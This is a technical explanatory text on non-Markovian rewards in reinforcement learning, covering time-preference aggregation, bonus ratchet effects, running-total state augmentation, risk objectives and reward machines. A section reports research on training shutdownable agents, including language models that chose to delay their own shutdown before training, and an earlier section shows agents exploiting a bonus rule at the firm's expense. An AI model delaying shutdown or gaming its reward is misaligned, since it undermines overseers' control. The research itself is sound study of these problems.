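History can also matter when every individual objective is Markovian. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. Work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals:

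| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But at the next step, the agent is in the same state and makes the same calculation, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proved that this conflict is general. If the individual objectives can have different discount factors, no combined objective on the original state can meet all three of these conditions: it obeys the usual axioms of expected utility, it is indifferent between two options whenever every individual objective is, and the agent's ranking of tomorrow's choices stays the same when tomorrow comes.

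The repair adds one weight per objective. At each step, the agent multiplies each weight by its objective's discount factor and divides it by a common discount factor. With a common factor of 0.9, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 after one step. Play is then worth about 0.28, less than the 0.3 from work, so the agent works from the second step onwards.

In this example the weight depends only on how many steps have passed, so a step counter would be enough memory. Pitis also allows discount factors to vary between states or actions, and then the weight depends on the agent's route. The designer can avoid the problem by giving both objectives the same discount factor, if that is acceptable. Under the repair, the priorities of the first step govern the agent forever. Pitis notes this as a drawback and suggests letting those priorities fade.

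Attitudes to risk can make the past matter too. Suppose an agent maximises the expected square root of its total winnings, a common way to model caution. It has already won either 0 or 100, and now chooses between a certain 4 and a 50 per cent chance of 10. After winning 0, the certain 4 is better, with an expected square root of 2 against about 1.58. After winning 100, the gamble is better, with about 10.24 against 10.20. An agent can't choose correctly in both cases if its state leaves out past winnings.

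For discount factors of at least 0.5, Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only by a shift and a positive scaling. No Markovian reward can therefore have a return that is the square root or logarithm of another's. They also showed that a single Markovian reward can reproduce an objective that combines several rewards only if that objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Raising the lower of two totals doesn't qualify, because the right choice depends on which total is lower.

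These results set a high standard, since the new reward has to rank every policy correctly, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate defend this standard by arguing that the ranking of imperfect policies matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum. They also note that tree-shaped environments are an exception. In these environments, a Markovian reward can transform the return in any way, because each state has only one route leading to it and so already records the history.

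Memory doesn't make every such objective expressible, however. Suppose the agent has one unit to give to A or B, and the goal is to maximise the smaller of their two *expected* totals. Giving the unit to A scores 0, and so does giving it to B, but choosing by a fair coin toss scores 0.5. Under a history-dependent reward, the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of the two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both. Memory also doesn't help with what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, such as always remaining able to return to the start, because these depend on what the agent could do rather than on what it has done.

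### The reply from the reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, due to the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward can capture every goal. The results above look like counterexamples. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories and over lotteries between histories. A Markovian reward can represent the goal, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, if and only if the ordering satisfies five axioms:

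- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
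- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

In terms of a utility function u, the fifth axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A is history A with step t in front. The other four are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they are enough for a history-dependent reward. The designer can always define the reward for a new step as the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it. The fifth axiom is what makes the reward Markovian.

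The security robot breaks the fifth axiom. After a morning at the north gate, an evening at the south gate is better than one at the north gate, but after a morning at the south gate, the preference reverses. A factor of at least 0 can shrink a preference but can't reverse it. Recording the morning's gate in the state removes the conflict, because "south after north" and "south after south" become different steps with their own rewards.

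Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as the state. Abel and colleagues take the state as given and ask what a reward defined on it can express. Bowling and colleagues accept that such rewards have limits, and note that enlarging the state can overcome a failure of the fifth axiom. Both are right, but practitioners still have to work out how large the state must be.

The first four axioms need separate treatment because adding memory can't repair a violation of independence. Bowling and colleagues show that a common kind of safety constraint, maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a floor, can violate both independence and continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a goal expressed as a Markovian reward must obey all five axioms, so it can't leave goods unranked when people consider them incomparable.

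### How memory helps an agent exploit a bonus

In the choice version of the bonus example, the agent earns most by holding profit down in quarter 1. Splitting each plan's reward into profit and bonus shows what this costs the firm:

| Plan | Expected profit | Expected bonus | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease, steady | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Push, gamble | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Push, steady | 6 | 0 | 6 |
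| Ease, gamble | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The plan that ranks highest under the agent's objective earns a third as much profit as pushing and playing steady. One-step Q-learning without memory learns to push and gamble. The previous section treated this as a failure, but it earns the firm a profit of 5.5. If the designer adds the quarter 1 profit to the state, the agent learns to ease, and profit falls to 2.

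Even in the luck version, where the agent can't influence the baseline, its gain from memory comes at the firm's expense. Remembering the coin's result raises the agent's average quarter 2 reward from 7 to 8. Average profit in that quarter falls from 2 to 1.75, because the agent gambles after a good quarter, while the average bonus rises from 5 to 6.25.

Choosing to make rewards depend on past results can create a problem that economists call the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise whose future targets rise with its current results, so it has to weigh the reward for doing well now against harder targets later. For example, workers who have already secured this year's bonus may slack off to avoid a higher target next year (W. P. Carey School of Business, *Year-end slacker or year-round performer*, 2018).

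People do hold back when they expect good performance to raise their future targets, which is known as the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments, although competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. London Business School's *Why sales targets can reduce performance* (2026) describes research at a large beverage company, where weaker ratcheting raised sales by around 19 per cent. The size of the effect is harder to establish among senior managers. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, warns that earlier statistical tests could detect a ratchet effect where none existed.

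### Bonus rules that weaken the ratchet

A designer can keep the bonus but change the baseline. The table shows the agent's best plan in the choice version under several baseline rules. The bonus for beating a target is still 10, and the agent still receives the profit as reward.

| Bonus rule | Agent's best plan | Expected profit | Does the reward depend on history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat last quarter's profit | Ease, steady | 2 | Yes |
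| Beat a fixed target of 1 | Push, steady | 6 | No |
| Beat a fixed target of 3 | Push, gamble | 5.5 | No |
| Beat 27% of last quarter's profit | Push, steady | 6 | Yes |
| 20% fee on record gains in total profit | Push, steady | 6 | Yes |

A fixed target removes the ratchet and makes the reward Markovian, but the firm has to choose a sensible level and keep it there. At a target of 3, the steady plan can't earn the bonus, so the agent gambles. If the firm revises the target after every good year, the ratchet returns over a longer period.

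The figure in the 27 per cent rule comes from data on bank managers. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the ratchet effect* reports that when a manager beat a target, the next target rose on average by 60 per cent of the excess if trust between manager and supervisor was low, and by 27 per cent if it was high. Managers in low-trust relationships who had already met their annual target performed at 87 per cent of the previous quarter's level. In the bonus example, with an initial target of 0, a quarter 1 profit of 4 would raise the next target to 2.4 at the 60 per cent rate and to 1.08 at the 27 per cent rate. The steady plan's profit of 2 beats only the lower target, so the agent has no reason to ease off under the 27 per cent rule.

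A fee on record gains pays the agent a share of any increase in total profit above its previous peak. The next section gives the formula. The fees add up to a share of the highest total the agent ever reaches, so holding profit back doesn't create a larger fee later. The record must be for total profit, however. A bonus for a record quarter would make the ratchet worse, because one excellent quarter would permanently raise the level that later quarters have to beat.

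Fees for record profits can still encourage gambling after a loss. If total profit is 10 below its peak, a certain gain of 8 earns no fee. A 25 per cent chance of gaining 12 might earn one, even though its average gain is only 3.

Another option is to compare the agent with its peers, since it can't lower their results by holding back. This works less well if the peers are copies of the same agent, because they may all learn to hold back together.

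### When the design relies on forgetting

Adding memory would defeat the purpose of some history-dependent rewards. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) use such a reward to train agents that have no preference about when people shut them down. They worry that a capable agent with the wrong goals might resist being switched off. They count an agent as having no preference between a short run and a long run if it chooses between them at random.

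Their agents collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. Each agent plays a series of identical rounds, called mini-episodes, and the reward for a coin of value c in round i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same run length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at the chosen length. Since λ lies between 0 and 1, repeating a length lowers the reward.

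In an example with two rounds, two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent always collects the most it can. The first round's reward is 1. The second round's reward is 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.949 if the agent repeats its choice and 0.9^−0.5 ≈ 1.054 if it switches. An agent that remembered the first round would always switch, for a total of 2.054. The agents in the experiment can't observe or remember earlier rounds, so an agent with a fixed choice repeats it and totals only 1.949. Their best policy is to toss a fair coin each round, for an average total of about 2.001.

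Thornley and colleagues proved that, with more than one round, every policy with the highest expected return is as random as possible about length and collects as much coin value as possible at each length. Because the best policy is random, they trained their agents with a policy-gradient method instead of Q-learning, since policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. On a randomness scale that runs from 0 to 1 when there are two lengths, these agents scored 0.99 and agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20. They collected 90 per cent of the coin value available at their chosen lengths, compared with 94 per cent for the ordinary agents.

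In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks on unfamiliar grids. With two training algorithms, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness and collected 11 and 18 per cent more of the available coin value than conventionally trained agents. The researchers had expected that value estimates might oscillate because the agents had no memory, making training unstable.

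A later account of the project, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports tests on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In these tests a model could delay its shutdown, but doing so lowered its score for any given run length. Before training, Qwen chose to delay with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Training cut Qwen's figure to 0.30 and Llama's to 0.23. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown when doing so would have raised its score for every run length, so it had partly learned a cruder rule, to avoid delay whatever the effect on its score.

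The coin scores don't reflect the reward an agent loses by choosing a shorter run, because they compare the agent only with what it could have collected at the length it chose. In the main grid of the 2024 experiments, the best coin is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one. An agent that picks lengths at random therefore averages 2.5 instead of 3, even with a perfect score. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions greatly reduce performance. Thornley and colleagues expect the loss to be small for advanced agents, which would face uncertain outcomes and should work normally without giving anything up to change when shutdown comes. The 2026 experiments did not test how much such agents achieve overall.

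The checks in the previous section would correctly flag this reward as history-dependent, but giving the agent the missing history would let it alternate instead of randomising. Including the number of the current round in the observation, or using a recurrent network whose internal vector carries over between rounds, could have the same effect.

### Keep, rewrite or drop

A designer can work through the decision in this order:

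1. Find two histories that end in the same state and action but earn different rewards. If the designer can't explain why they should differ, drop the dependence.
2. Build a version small enough to solve by hand, and find the best plan for an agent that remembers everything. Judge the plan by the real outcome, such as profit, rather than by the reward.
3. If that outcome is bad, rewrite the reward. Start with any baseline that the agent can influence, and replace it with a fixed target, a peer comparison or a payment on the running total. Then solve the small version again.
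4. If the outcome is good, check whether a simpler task would do, such as a fixed order for the two gates or one discount factor for both objectives.
5. If the dependence is still needed, check that the goal scores individual histories rather than averages across them. If it does, keep the reward and add memory, unless the design relies on the agent not having any.

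## Adding running totals to the state

A designer who knows the reward rule also knows which facts about the past it uses. The most direct fix is to compute those facts at every step and add them to the agent's state. For the profit bonus, adding last quarter's profit is enough.

The memory variable h holds this information. After each step, a fixed rule u computes its new value from its old value and the latest reward:

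h′ = u(h, r)

For the bonus, u replaces the old profit with the new one. The agent chooses its actions based on the augmented state (s, h) rather than s alone. If the reward depends on a sequence of events rather than amounts, h can be the state of a finite automaton, which the next section covers.

### The bonus example with memory

In the choice version, the state "quarter 2" splits into two states, one for each quarter 1 profit. Each has its own estimates:

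| Augmented state | Steady plan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter 2, last profit 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Quarter 2, last profit 4 | 2 | 4 |

These values stay correct whatever the agent does in quarter 1, because none of them mixes episodes with different baselines. One-step Q-learning now has these targets for quarter 1:

- ease: 0 + max(12, 4) = 12
- push: 4 + max(2, 4) = 8

With running totals in its state, the agent eases, then plays steady, and earns 12. Easing and pushing now lead to different states, so the agent can credit the value of a low baseline to the action that created it. Q-learning can learn this plan even from the log of coin-toss choices. Without memory, it learned a plan worth only 6 from the same log.

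Memory also keeps a Monte Carlo learner from getting stuck at 8, because the agent no longer has to change both decisions together. With the profit in the state, the agent can learn from a few exploratory episodes that the steady plan is better after a profit of 0, while still gambling after a profit of 4. Easing then becomes the better choice in quarter 1.

The same table gives the best policy for the luck version, with its average quarter 2 reward of 8.

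### Paying the change in the objective

The bonus arrives in the quarter when it is earned, so only the state had to change. Other objectives score a whole episode, for example by its highest or average reward. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a general way to turn such an objective into ordinary rewards.

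Let f(r₀, …, rₙ) be the score for an episode with rewards r₀ to rₙ. At each step, the agent receives the change in the score so far:

pₜ = f(r₀, …, rₜ) − f(r₀, …, rₜ₋₁)

The score before the first reward counts as 0. Over an episode, the payments add up to

[f(r₀) − 0] + [f(r₀, r₁) − f(r₀)] + … + [f(r₀, …, rₙ) − f(r₀, …, rₙ₋₁)] = f(r₀, …, rₙ)

because every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

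The memory variable h must contain enough information that h and the latest raw reward determine both the history-dependent reward and the next value of h. If it does, the augmented process is an MDP, because the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and raw reward, and no other information about the past is needed.

The per-step rewards add up to the score in every episode, so their expected total equals the expected score under every policy. A policy that is optimal for these rewards is therefore optimal for the original objective. Q-learning's convergence proof and the guarantees for policy-gradient methods apply to the augmented process.

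A designer could also give the whole score as a reward at the end of the episode. The total reward would be the same, but the agent would wait longer for feedback. For this reason, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) prefer rewarding the change in score in *AETDICE*, where their method learns from a fixed dataset.

Nägele and colleagues use an example to show why both the rewards and the state have to change. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the score is the smaller of the two rewards in the episode. After seeing the first reward, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. If the first reward was 1, the gamble is better, because it gives an average score of 0.7 and the certain 0 gives a score of 0. If the first reward was −1, the certain 0 is better, because the score is already −1 and the gamble can only lower it.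 An agent that remembers the first reward can therefore average −0.15, while always gambling averages −0.2 and always taking the certain 0 averages −0.5. An earlier method by Cui and Yu, which changes the Q-learning update but not the state, learns to always take the certain 0, the worst of the three policies. Their guarantee covers only deterministic environments.

### Memories for common objectives

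Some valid memory always exists, because h could be the full list of past rewards. But that list grows with every step. Many useful objectives need only a few numbers:

| Objective | Memory h | Payment for a new reward r |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | Highest so far | max(0, r − h) |
| Lowest reward | Lowest so far | min(0, r − h) |
| Average reward | Sum and number of rewards | New average − old average |
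| Sharpe ratio | Average reward, average squared reward, number of rewards | New ratio − old ratio |
| Highest running total | Distance below the record | max(0, r − h) |

When the objective is the highest or lowest reward, the first adjusted reward equals the first original reward. Nägele and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition that covers every row of the table. If the objective is a function of the step number and k quantities, and the designer can update each quantity from its old value and the latest reward, then adding k + 1 numbers to the state is enough.

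The Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of investment performance, is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, so it favours steady gains. If a portfolio has returned 1 per cent and then 3 per cent, the average is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the ratio is 2. A third return of 2 per cent raises the ratio to about 2.45, so the reward, which is the change in the ratio, is 0.45. A third return of 6 per cent would instead lower the ratio to about 1.62, for a reward of −0.38, because it roughly doubles the standard deviation but raises the average by only two thirds. The agent needs the earlier returns to tell which third return is better for the ratio. The ratio is undefined after a single return, when the standard deviation is 0, so rewards have to start at the second step.

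The last row of the table gives the formula for the fee on record gains from the previous section. Investment funds often charge such a fee, and call the record a high-water mark. The memory starts at 0 and follows the rule h′ = max(0, h − r). With profits of 3, −2, 1 and 4, it works like this:

| Profit | Running total | Distance below record before this profit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
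| −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The payments add up to 6, the highest total the portfolio reached. A manager with a 20 per cent fee would receive 0.6 in the first period and 0.6 in the last, for a total of 1.2, which is 20 per cent of 6.

Rewarding the agent for its highest running total also suits search problems, in which the agent changes a design step by step and only the best version matters. If each step's reward is the reduction in cost, the highest running total is the largest total reduction the agent achieved at any point, so the agent loses nothing by making the design temporarily worse. *To the Max* (2024) similarly notes that, when the objective is the highest single reward, an agent whose state includes its best reward so far has no incentive to stay at a local optimum.

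### Experiments with exact objectives

Nägele and colleagues tested their method on Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft in a random wind. They kept the usual rewards for landing safely and saving fuel, and subtracted a penalty proportional to the highest speed in the episode. The memory was the highest speed so far. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, using five random seeds for each of several penalty sizes.

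The comparison agents received a conventional penalty on squared speed at every step. The agents with the exact penalty consistently achieved a better trade-off between top speed and the usual rewards. This is good evidence for training on the real objective instead of a convenient substitute, but weaker evidence for the value of the memory itself, because the comparison agents had a different reward as well as a smaller state.

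The second test was portfolio management. Each agent divided its money every day among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, with data from 2006 to 2021. Nägele and colleagues trained five agents on five years of data, picked the one that did best in the following year, and tested it on the year after that. They did this for ten periods, each starting a year after the last, and repeated the whole procedure with five sets of seeds.

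One group of agents received the change in the exact Sharpe ratio as its reward. The other received the differential Sharpe ratio, an approximation that John Moody and Matthew Saffell helped develop to give trading agents a reward at every step.

| Average Sharpe ratio | Exact | Differential |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 13.33 ± 1.14 | 10.51 ± 1.65 |
| Selection years | 1.35 ± 0.15 | 1.43 ± 0.18 |
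| Test years | 0.51 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.26 |

The exact version scored higher on the training data, as expected from the theory, but not on new data. Scores in both groups fell from above 10 to about 0.5, so overfitting mattered far more than the approximation in the reward. Nägele and colleagues expect the exact ratio to outperform the approximation once someone solves the overfitting, for instance with realistic market simulators, but they haven't shown this.

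The gains in their search experiments were more practical. In one experiment, the agent simplified diagrams that represent quantum processes. An agent rewarded for the best diagram it found reached the best performance in about half as many training steps as an agent with ordinary rewards. In another, agents built quantum programs for error correction. The new reward improved average performance over training by 3 to 62 per cent on five tasks that involved preparing a given quantum state, but made almost no difference on five tasks that involved finding new codes.

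When episodes lasted many hundreds of steps, agents trained with the new reward were slow to start learning. Nägele and colleagues suspect that early in training an agent mostly makes the design worse, so it receives a reward of 0 at nearly every step. They suggest starting with short episodes and lengthening them.

### Risk and the reward so far

An investor may care about how bad the worst outcomes are as well as the average. With an objective like this, the best action usually depends on the total reward so far, even if every raw reward is Markovian. The best action also depended on the total in the earlier example of the square root of total winnings.

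Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 per cent. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 4 with equal probability, then chooses between a certain 2 and a coin toss for 0 or 6. The designer wants to maximise CVaR for the worst half of cases.

| Choice after 0 | Choice after 4 | Four equally likely totals | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
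| Certain 2 | Certain 2 | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 2 |
| Coin toss | Coin toss | 0, 4, 6, 10 | 2 |
| Certain 2 | Coin toss | 2, 2, 4, 10 | 2 |
| Coin toss | Certain 2 | 0, 6, 6, 6 | 3 |

The best plan is to take the risk after a bad start and avoid it after a good one. An agent that doesn't know its first reward can't follow this plan. It gets a CVaR of 2 whether it always takes the certain 2, always tosses the coin, or chooses between them at random.

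CVaR compares episodes with one another, so it isn't a score that each episode can earn separately. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, solved this problem with a known formula for CVaR. They worked with costs, but for a total reward G and the worst share q of cases, the formula becomes

CVaR = max over b of { b − E[max(0, b − G)] / q }

Here b is a threshold, and max(0, b − G) is how far an episode falls short of it. For any fixed b, the agent has the ordinary objective of minimizing the average shortfall. The memory is the distance still to go, which starts at b and falls by the amount of each reward. The designer solves this problem for different values of b and keeps the best.

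In the example, the best threshold is 6. After a first reward of 0, the agent needs 6 more to reach it. The certain 2 leaves a shortfall of 4, while the coin toss leaves a shortfall of 6 or 0, an average of 3, so the agent tosses the coin. After a first reward of 4, the agent needs 2 more. The certain 2 leaves no shortfall, while the coin toss leaves an average of 1, so the agent takes the certain 2. The average shortfall over both cases is 1.5, and the CVaR is 6 − 1.5/0.5 = 3.

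Bäuerle and Ott proved that the state and this remaining distance are all the decision needs from the history. Related objectives require adding similar quantities to the state. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) subtracts each reward from a target in the same way and then uses ordinary dynamic programming. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) tracks the total cost so far. If the risk concerns the largest single cost instead of the total, the added quantity is a running maximum, as in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021).

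An agent whose rewards follow prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of how people judge risk, also needs the total. In a common version, losses relative to a reference point count 2.25 times as much as gains. Even ignoring the model's other features, the value of a coin toss for +5 or −5 therefore depends on the total. If the total is 10 above the reference point, it stays above that point either way, so the toss changes the value by 0 on average. If the total is exactly at the reference point, the toss changes the value by (5 − 2.25 × 5)/2 ≈ −3.1 on average.

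The full theory also distorts probabilities, so that rare events count for more than they should. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the state, the reward so far and the time are still enough information for an optimal policy. This holds for any objective that depends only on the distribution of the final total, if each reward is a fixed function of the state and action. But adding this information to the state doesn't always turn the objective into a sum of rewards. The best policy may have to be random, and no Bellman equation holds. Q-learning relies on such an equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the next states. Lepel and Barakat therefore use a policy-gradient method that learns from complete episodes.

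### One agent, many targets

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of running total the agent's stock, and calls adding it to the state "stock augmentation". The designer can choose any starting stock and use it as an instruction. Suppose each apple adds 1 to the stock and the agent's goal is to finish with a stock as close to 0 as possible. The agent will collect three apples if it starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2.

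They tested this on the video game Pong with a neural network that receives the stock along with the screen. The starting stock set a target for the points difference, with later points discounted, and a single trained agent had to meet each target rather than play to win. For targets from −4 to 2, its average error was between 0.14 and 0.29. For a target of 4, it averaged only 2.26, which they attribute to a lack of useful training data for high scores.

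Starting each game with a random stock gave too little variety later in the game, so the researchers rewrote the stored experience before each update. They gave each sequence a new starting stock and recalculated the later values. The rewritten experience was as valid as the original because Pong's ball and paddles move the same way whatever the stock is. The researchers could not reproduce their results without this step.

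### Choosing and scaling the variable

Two histories can share a value of h if the same future would always bring the same rewards after either one. For the fee on record gains, the distance below the record meets this test, so the agent doesn't need the total and the record separately. If it had both, it would have to learn that a total of 50 with a record of 52 calls for the same decisions as a total of 100 with a record of 102. In the bonus example, h needs only a single bit that records whether last quarter's profit was below 2. Storing the profit itself is safer if the firm might add new plans later.

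Some objectives need no memory. Kim and colleagues point out that if the score is a weighted sum of the rewards, the change in the score does not depend on the total so far.

Keeping the memory small matters most when the agent stores its value estimates in a table. With 100 states and 50 values of h, the table has 5,000 rows. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) notes that an agent that treats each combination of state and h as a separate state can't apply what it learns about the environment at one value of h to another, even though the environment behaves the same way at both.

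Rewriting the stored experience, as in the Pong experiment, solves this when the designer knows the reward rule and the memory doesn't affect the environment. It can also fill a gap in the data. A firm that has always pushed has no record of the steady plan after a profit of 0. But its logs show that the steady plan earns a profit of 2, which would earn a bonus under the bonus rule because it beats 0, so the designer can calculate the missing reward of 12. The agent would still have to find out what easing does.

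For a neural network, the memory h should have roughly the same scale as the other inputs. A profit of 3,000,000 next to a speed of 0.5 will make training difficult, so the designer should divide profits by a typical amount. That amount should stay fixed, because changing it during training would give the same input different meanings at different times. The update rule should use the raw reward. If the training program clips rewards to between −1 and 1 before it updates h, the agent will see the wrong total.

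### Deadlines, discounting and growing totals

In an episode of fixed length, the best action can depend on how much time is left. Suppose a fund is 2 below its record, and at each step the agent can take a certain gain of 1 or a 25 per cent chance of gaining 3. On the last step, only the gamble can earn a fee. With ten steps left, the certain gain is better because it has a higher average and there is enough time to pass the record. The state should therefore include the number of steps left, unless it already includes the time in another form, such as "quarter 2".

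Discounting changes the sum of the rewards. In the example of the record fee, the rewards of 3, 0, 0 and 3 add up to 6. With γ = 0.9, their discounted sum is 3 + 0.9³ × 3 ≈ 5.19, so the agent would give up some of the final record to reach part of it sooner. The simplest solution is to use γ = 1 in short episodes. If the algorithm requires a lower value, the designer can give a reward of γ times the new score minus the old score. The rewards are then 2.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 2.4, with a discounted sum of 0.9⁴ × 6 ≈ 3.94. When all episodes have the same length, this sum is a fixed multiple of the true score, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

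When the objective concerns the discounted return, Ávila Pires and colleagues update the stock as c′ = (c + r)/γ, which expresses past rewards in the units of the current step. This creates a different problem, because dividing by γ at every step inflates the stock. With γ = 0.997, a stock of 1 grows to about 20 after 1,000 steps without reward. In one of their experiments, agents sometimes wandered without earning anything while their stock, which had started below 0, grew so negative that no future reward could make up for it. An alternative in earlier work is to store the discounted sum and the current discount factor γᵗ as two separate numbers.

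Discounting can also leave the agent with little influence late in an episode. In the Pong experiment, a point scored after 25 seconds counted for about 0.32 as much as one scored at the start, so Ávila Pires and colleagues cut the episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds.

In a task that never ends, a running total can grow without limit, so the agent keeps meeting values it has never seen. The designer can sometimes replace the total with a difference, such as the distance below the record, or reset it every year if the contract does. The designer can also cap the total at a point beyond which larger values no longer affect the decision. In Bäuerle and Ott's problem, for example, costs can't be negative, so once the total passes the threshold, every further cost counts in full. The agent should then minimise its expected cost, however far past the threshold the total is.

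Rewards can stay bounded even when the running total is unbounded. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a running total of constraint violations to the state and gives a reward equal to the change in a penalty function of that total. The penalty function's slope is limited, so one step can change the penalty only by a limited amount. An earlier approach gave a reward of minus infinity after any violation, which suits constraints that the agent must never break but makes the values much harder to analyse.

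### Keeping the variable available after training

Unlike an ordinary agent, an agent with a running total of rewards in its state still needs rewards after it has finished learning, because it can't update the total without them. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, say that earlier work had overlooked this requirement. It causes no difficulty in a video game or in online trading, where the rewards remain available. But engineers often train robots using motion-capture systems or thermal cameras to measure the reward, and this equipment may be missing where the robot is put to work.

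The bonus example could have the same problem. If the accounts for quarter 1 aren't ready when the agent has to choose its plan for quarter 2, the agent can't use the profit from quarter 1. The designer should check this before training and give the agent only the information it will have when deployed.

A model that predicts rewards can replace the missing measurements, but adding it after training is risky. In Vamplew and Foale's example, the agent tries to maximize the smaller of two objectives' totals. On one route, the first step gives 4 to one objective at random, and the agent then chooses which objective gets another 4. If it observes the first reward, it gives the second to the other objective and scores 4 every time.

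A reward model would predict the average for the first step, which is 2 for each objective. The agent has never seen that pair of values in training and can't tell from it which objective is behind, so it picks the wrong one half the time and scores 2 on average. Another route always gives 3 to both objectives. An agent trained from the start with the reward model's predictions in its state could learn to take that route and score 3.

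## Writing or learning the memory as a finite automaton

Running totals suit rewards that depend on amounts, but other rewards depend on which events have happened and in what order. For example, a robot that should bring coffee to an office can earn its reward only after picking up the coffee. For such rewards, the memory variable h can be the state of a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur. A reward machine is a finite automaton that also outputs a reward at each step.

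A designer who knows the reward rule can write the automaton by hand. If nobody knows the rule, the agent can try to learn the automaton from experience, but this takes much more data.

### From temporal logic to reward machines

In the temporal logic that Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove used in 1996, a reward formula might be "the agent is in the office now, and at some time in the past it was at the coffee machine". This refers to the whole past, but one bit of memory is enough to check it:

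coffee so far = coffee at this step, or coffee so far at the previous step

The operator "previously" also needs one bit, which stores whether its argument was true one step ago. A formula with k such operators therefore needs at most 2ᵏ memory states.

Ten years later, Thiébaux and colleagues presented a software platform for planning with such rewards. Both groups assumed the planner had the reward rule from the start. Later researchers moved to other temporal logics. Gaon and Brafman note that one of these, linear dynamic logic on finite traces, can express exactly the conditions that finite automata can recognise.

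A designer can therefore skip the logic and write the automaton directly, as with reward machines, which were first proposed in 2018. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) argues in full that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide the program from the agent. An agent that knows the task has two stages can use that to learn faster. Designers who prefer temporal logic can still start there, because software can translate several logics into reward machines.

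### Building the machine for "coffee, then office"

A reward machine needs a list of events and a labelling function L(s, a, s′), which returns the events that occur when action a takes the environment from state s to state s′. The machine has a start state and may have terminal states, which end the episode. Two fixed rules, δ and ρ, give the next machine state and the reward:

h′ = δ(h, L(s, a, s′))

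r = ρ(h, L(s, a, s′))

In a more general version, each machine state outputs a reward function instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on details not in the list of events.

The standard test environment is an office on a grid of 12 by 9 cells. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It should visit a coffee machine and then the office, without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine has two ordinary states:

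| Machine state | Coffee | Office | Decoration | No event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Go to "has coffee", reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | End, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Has coffee | Stay, reward 0 | End, reward 1 | End, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |

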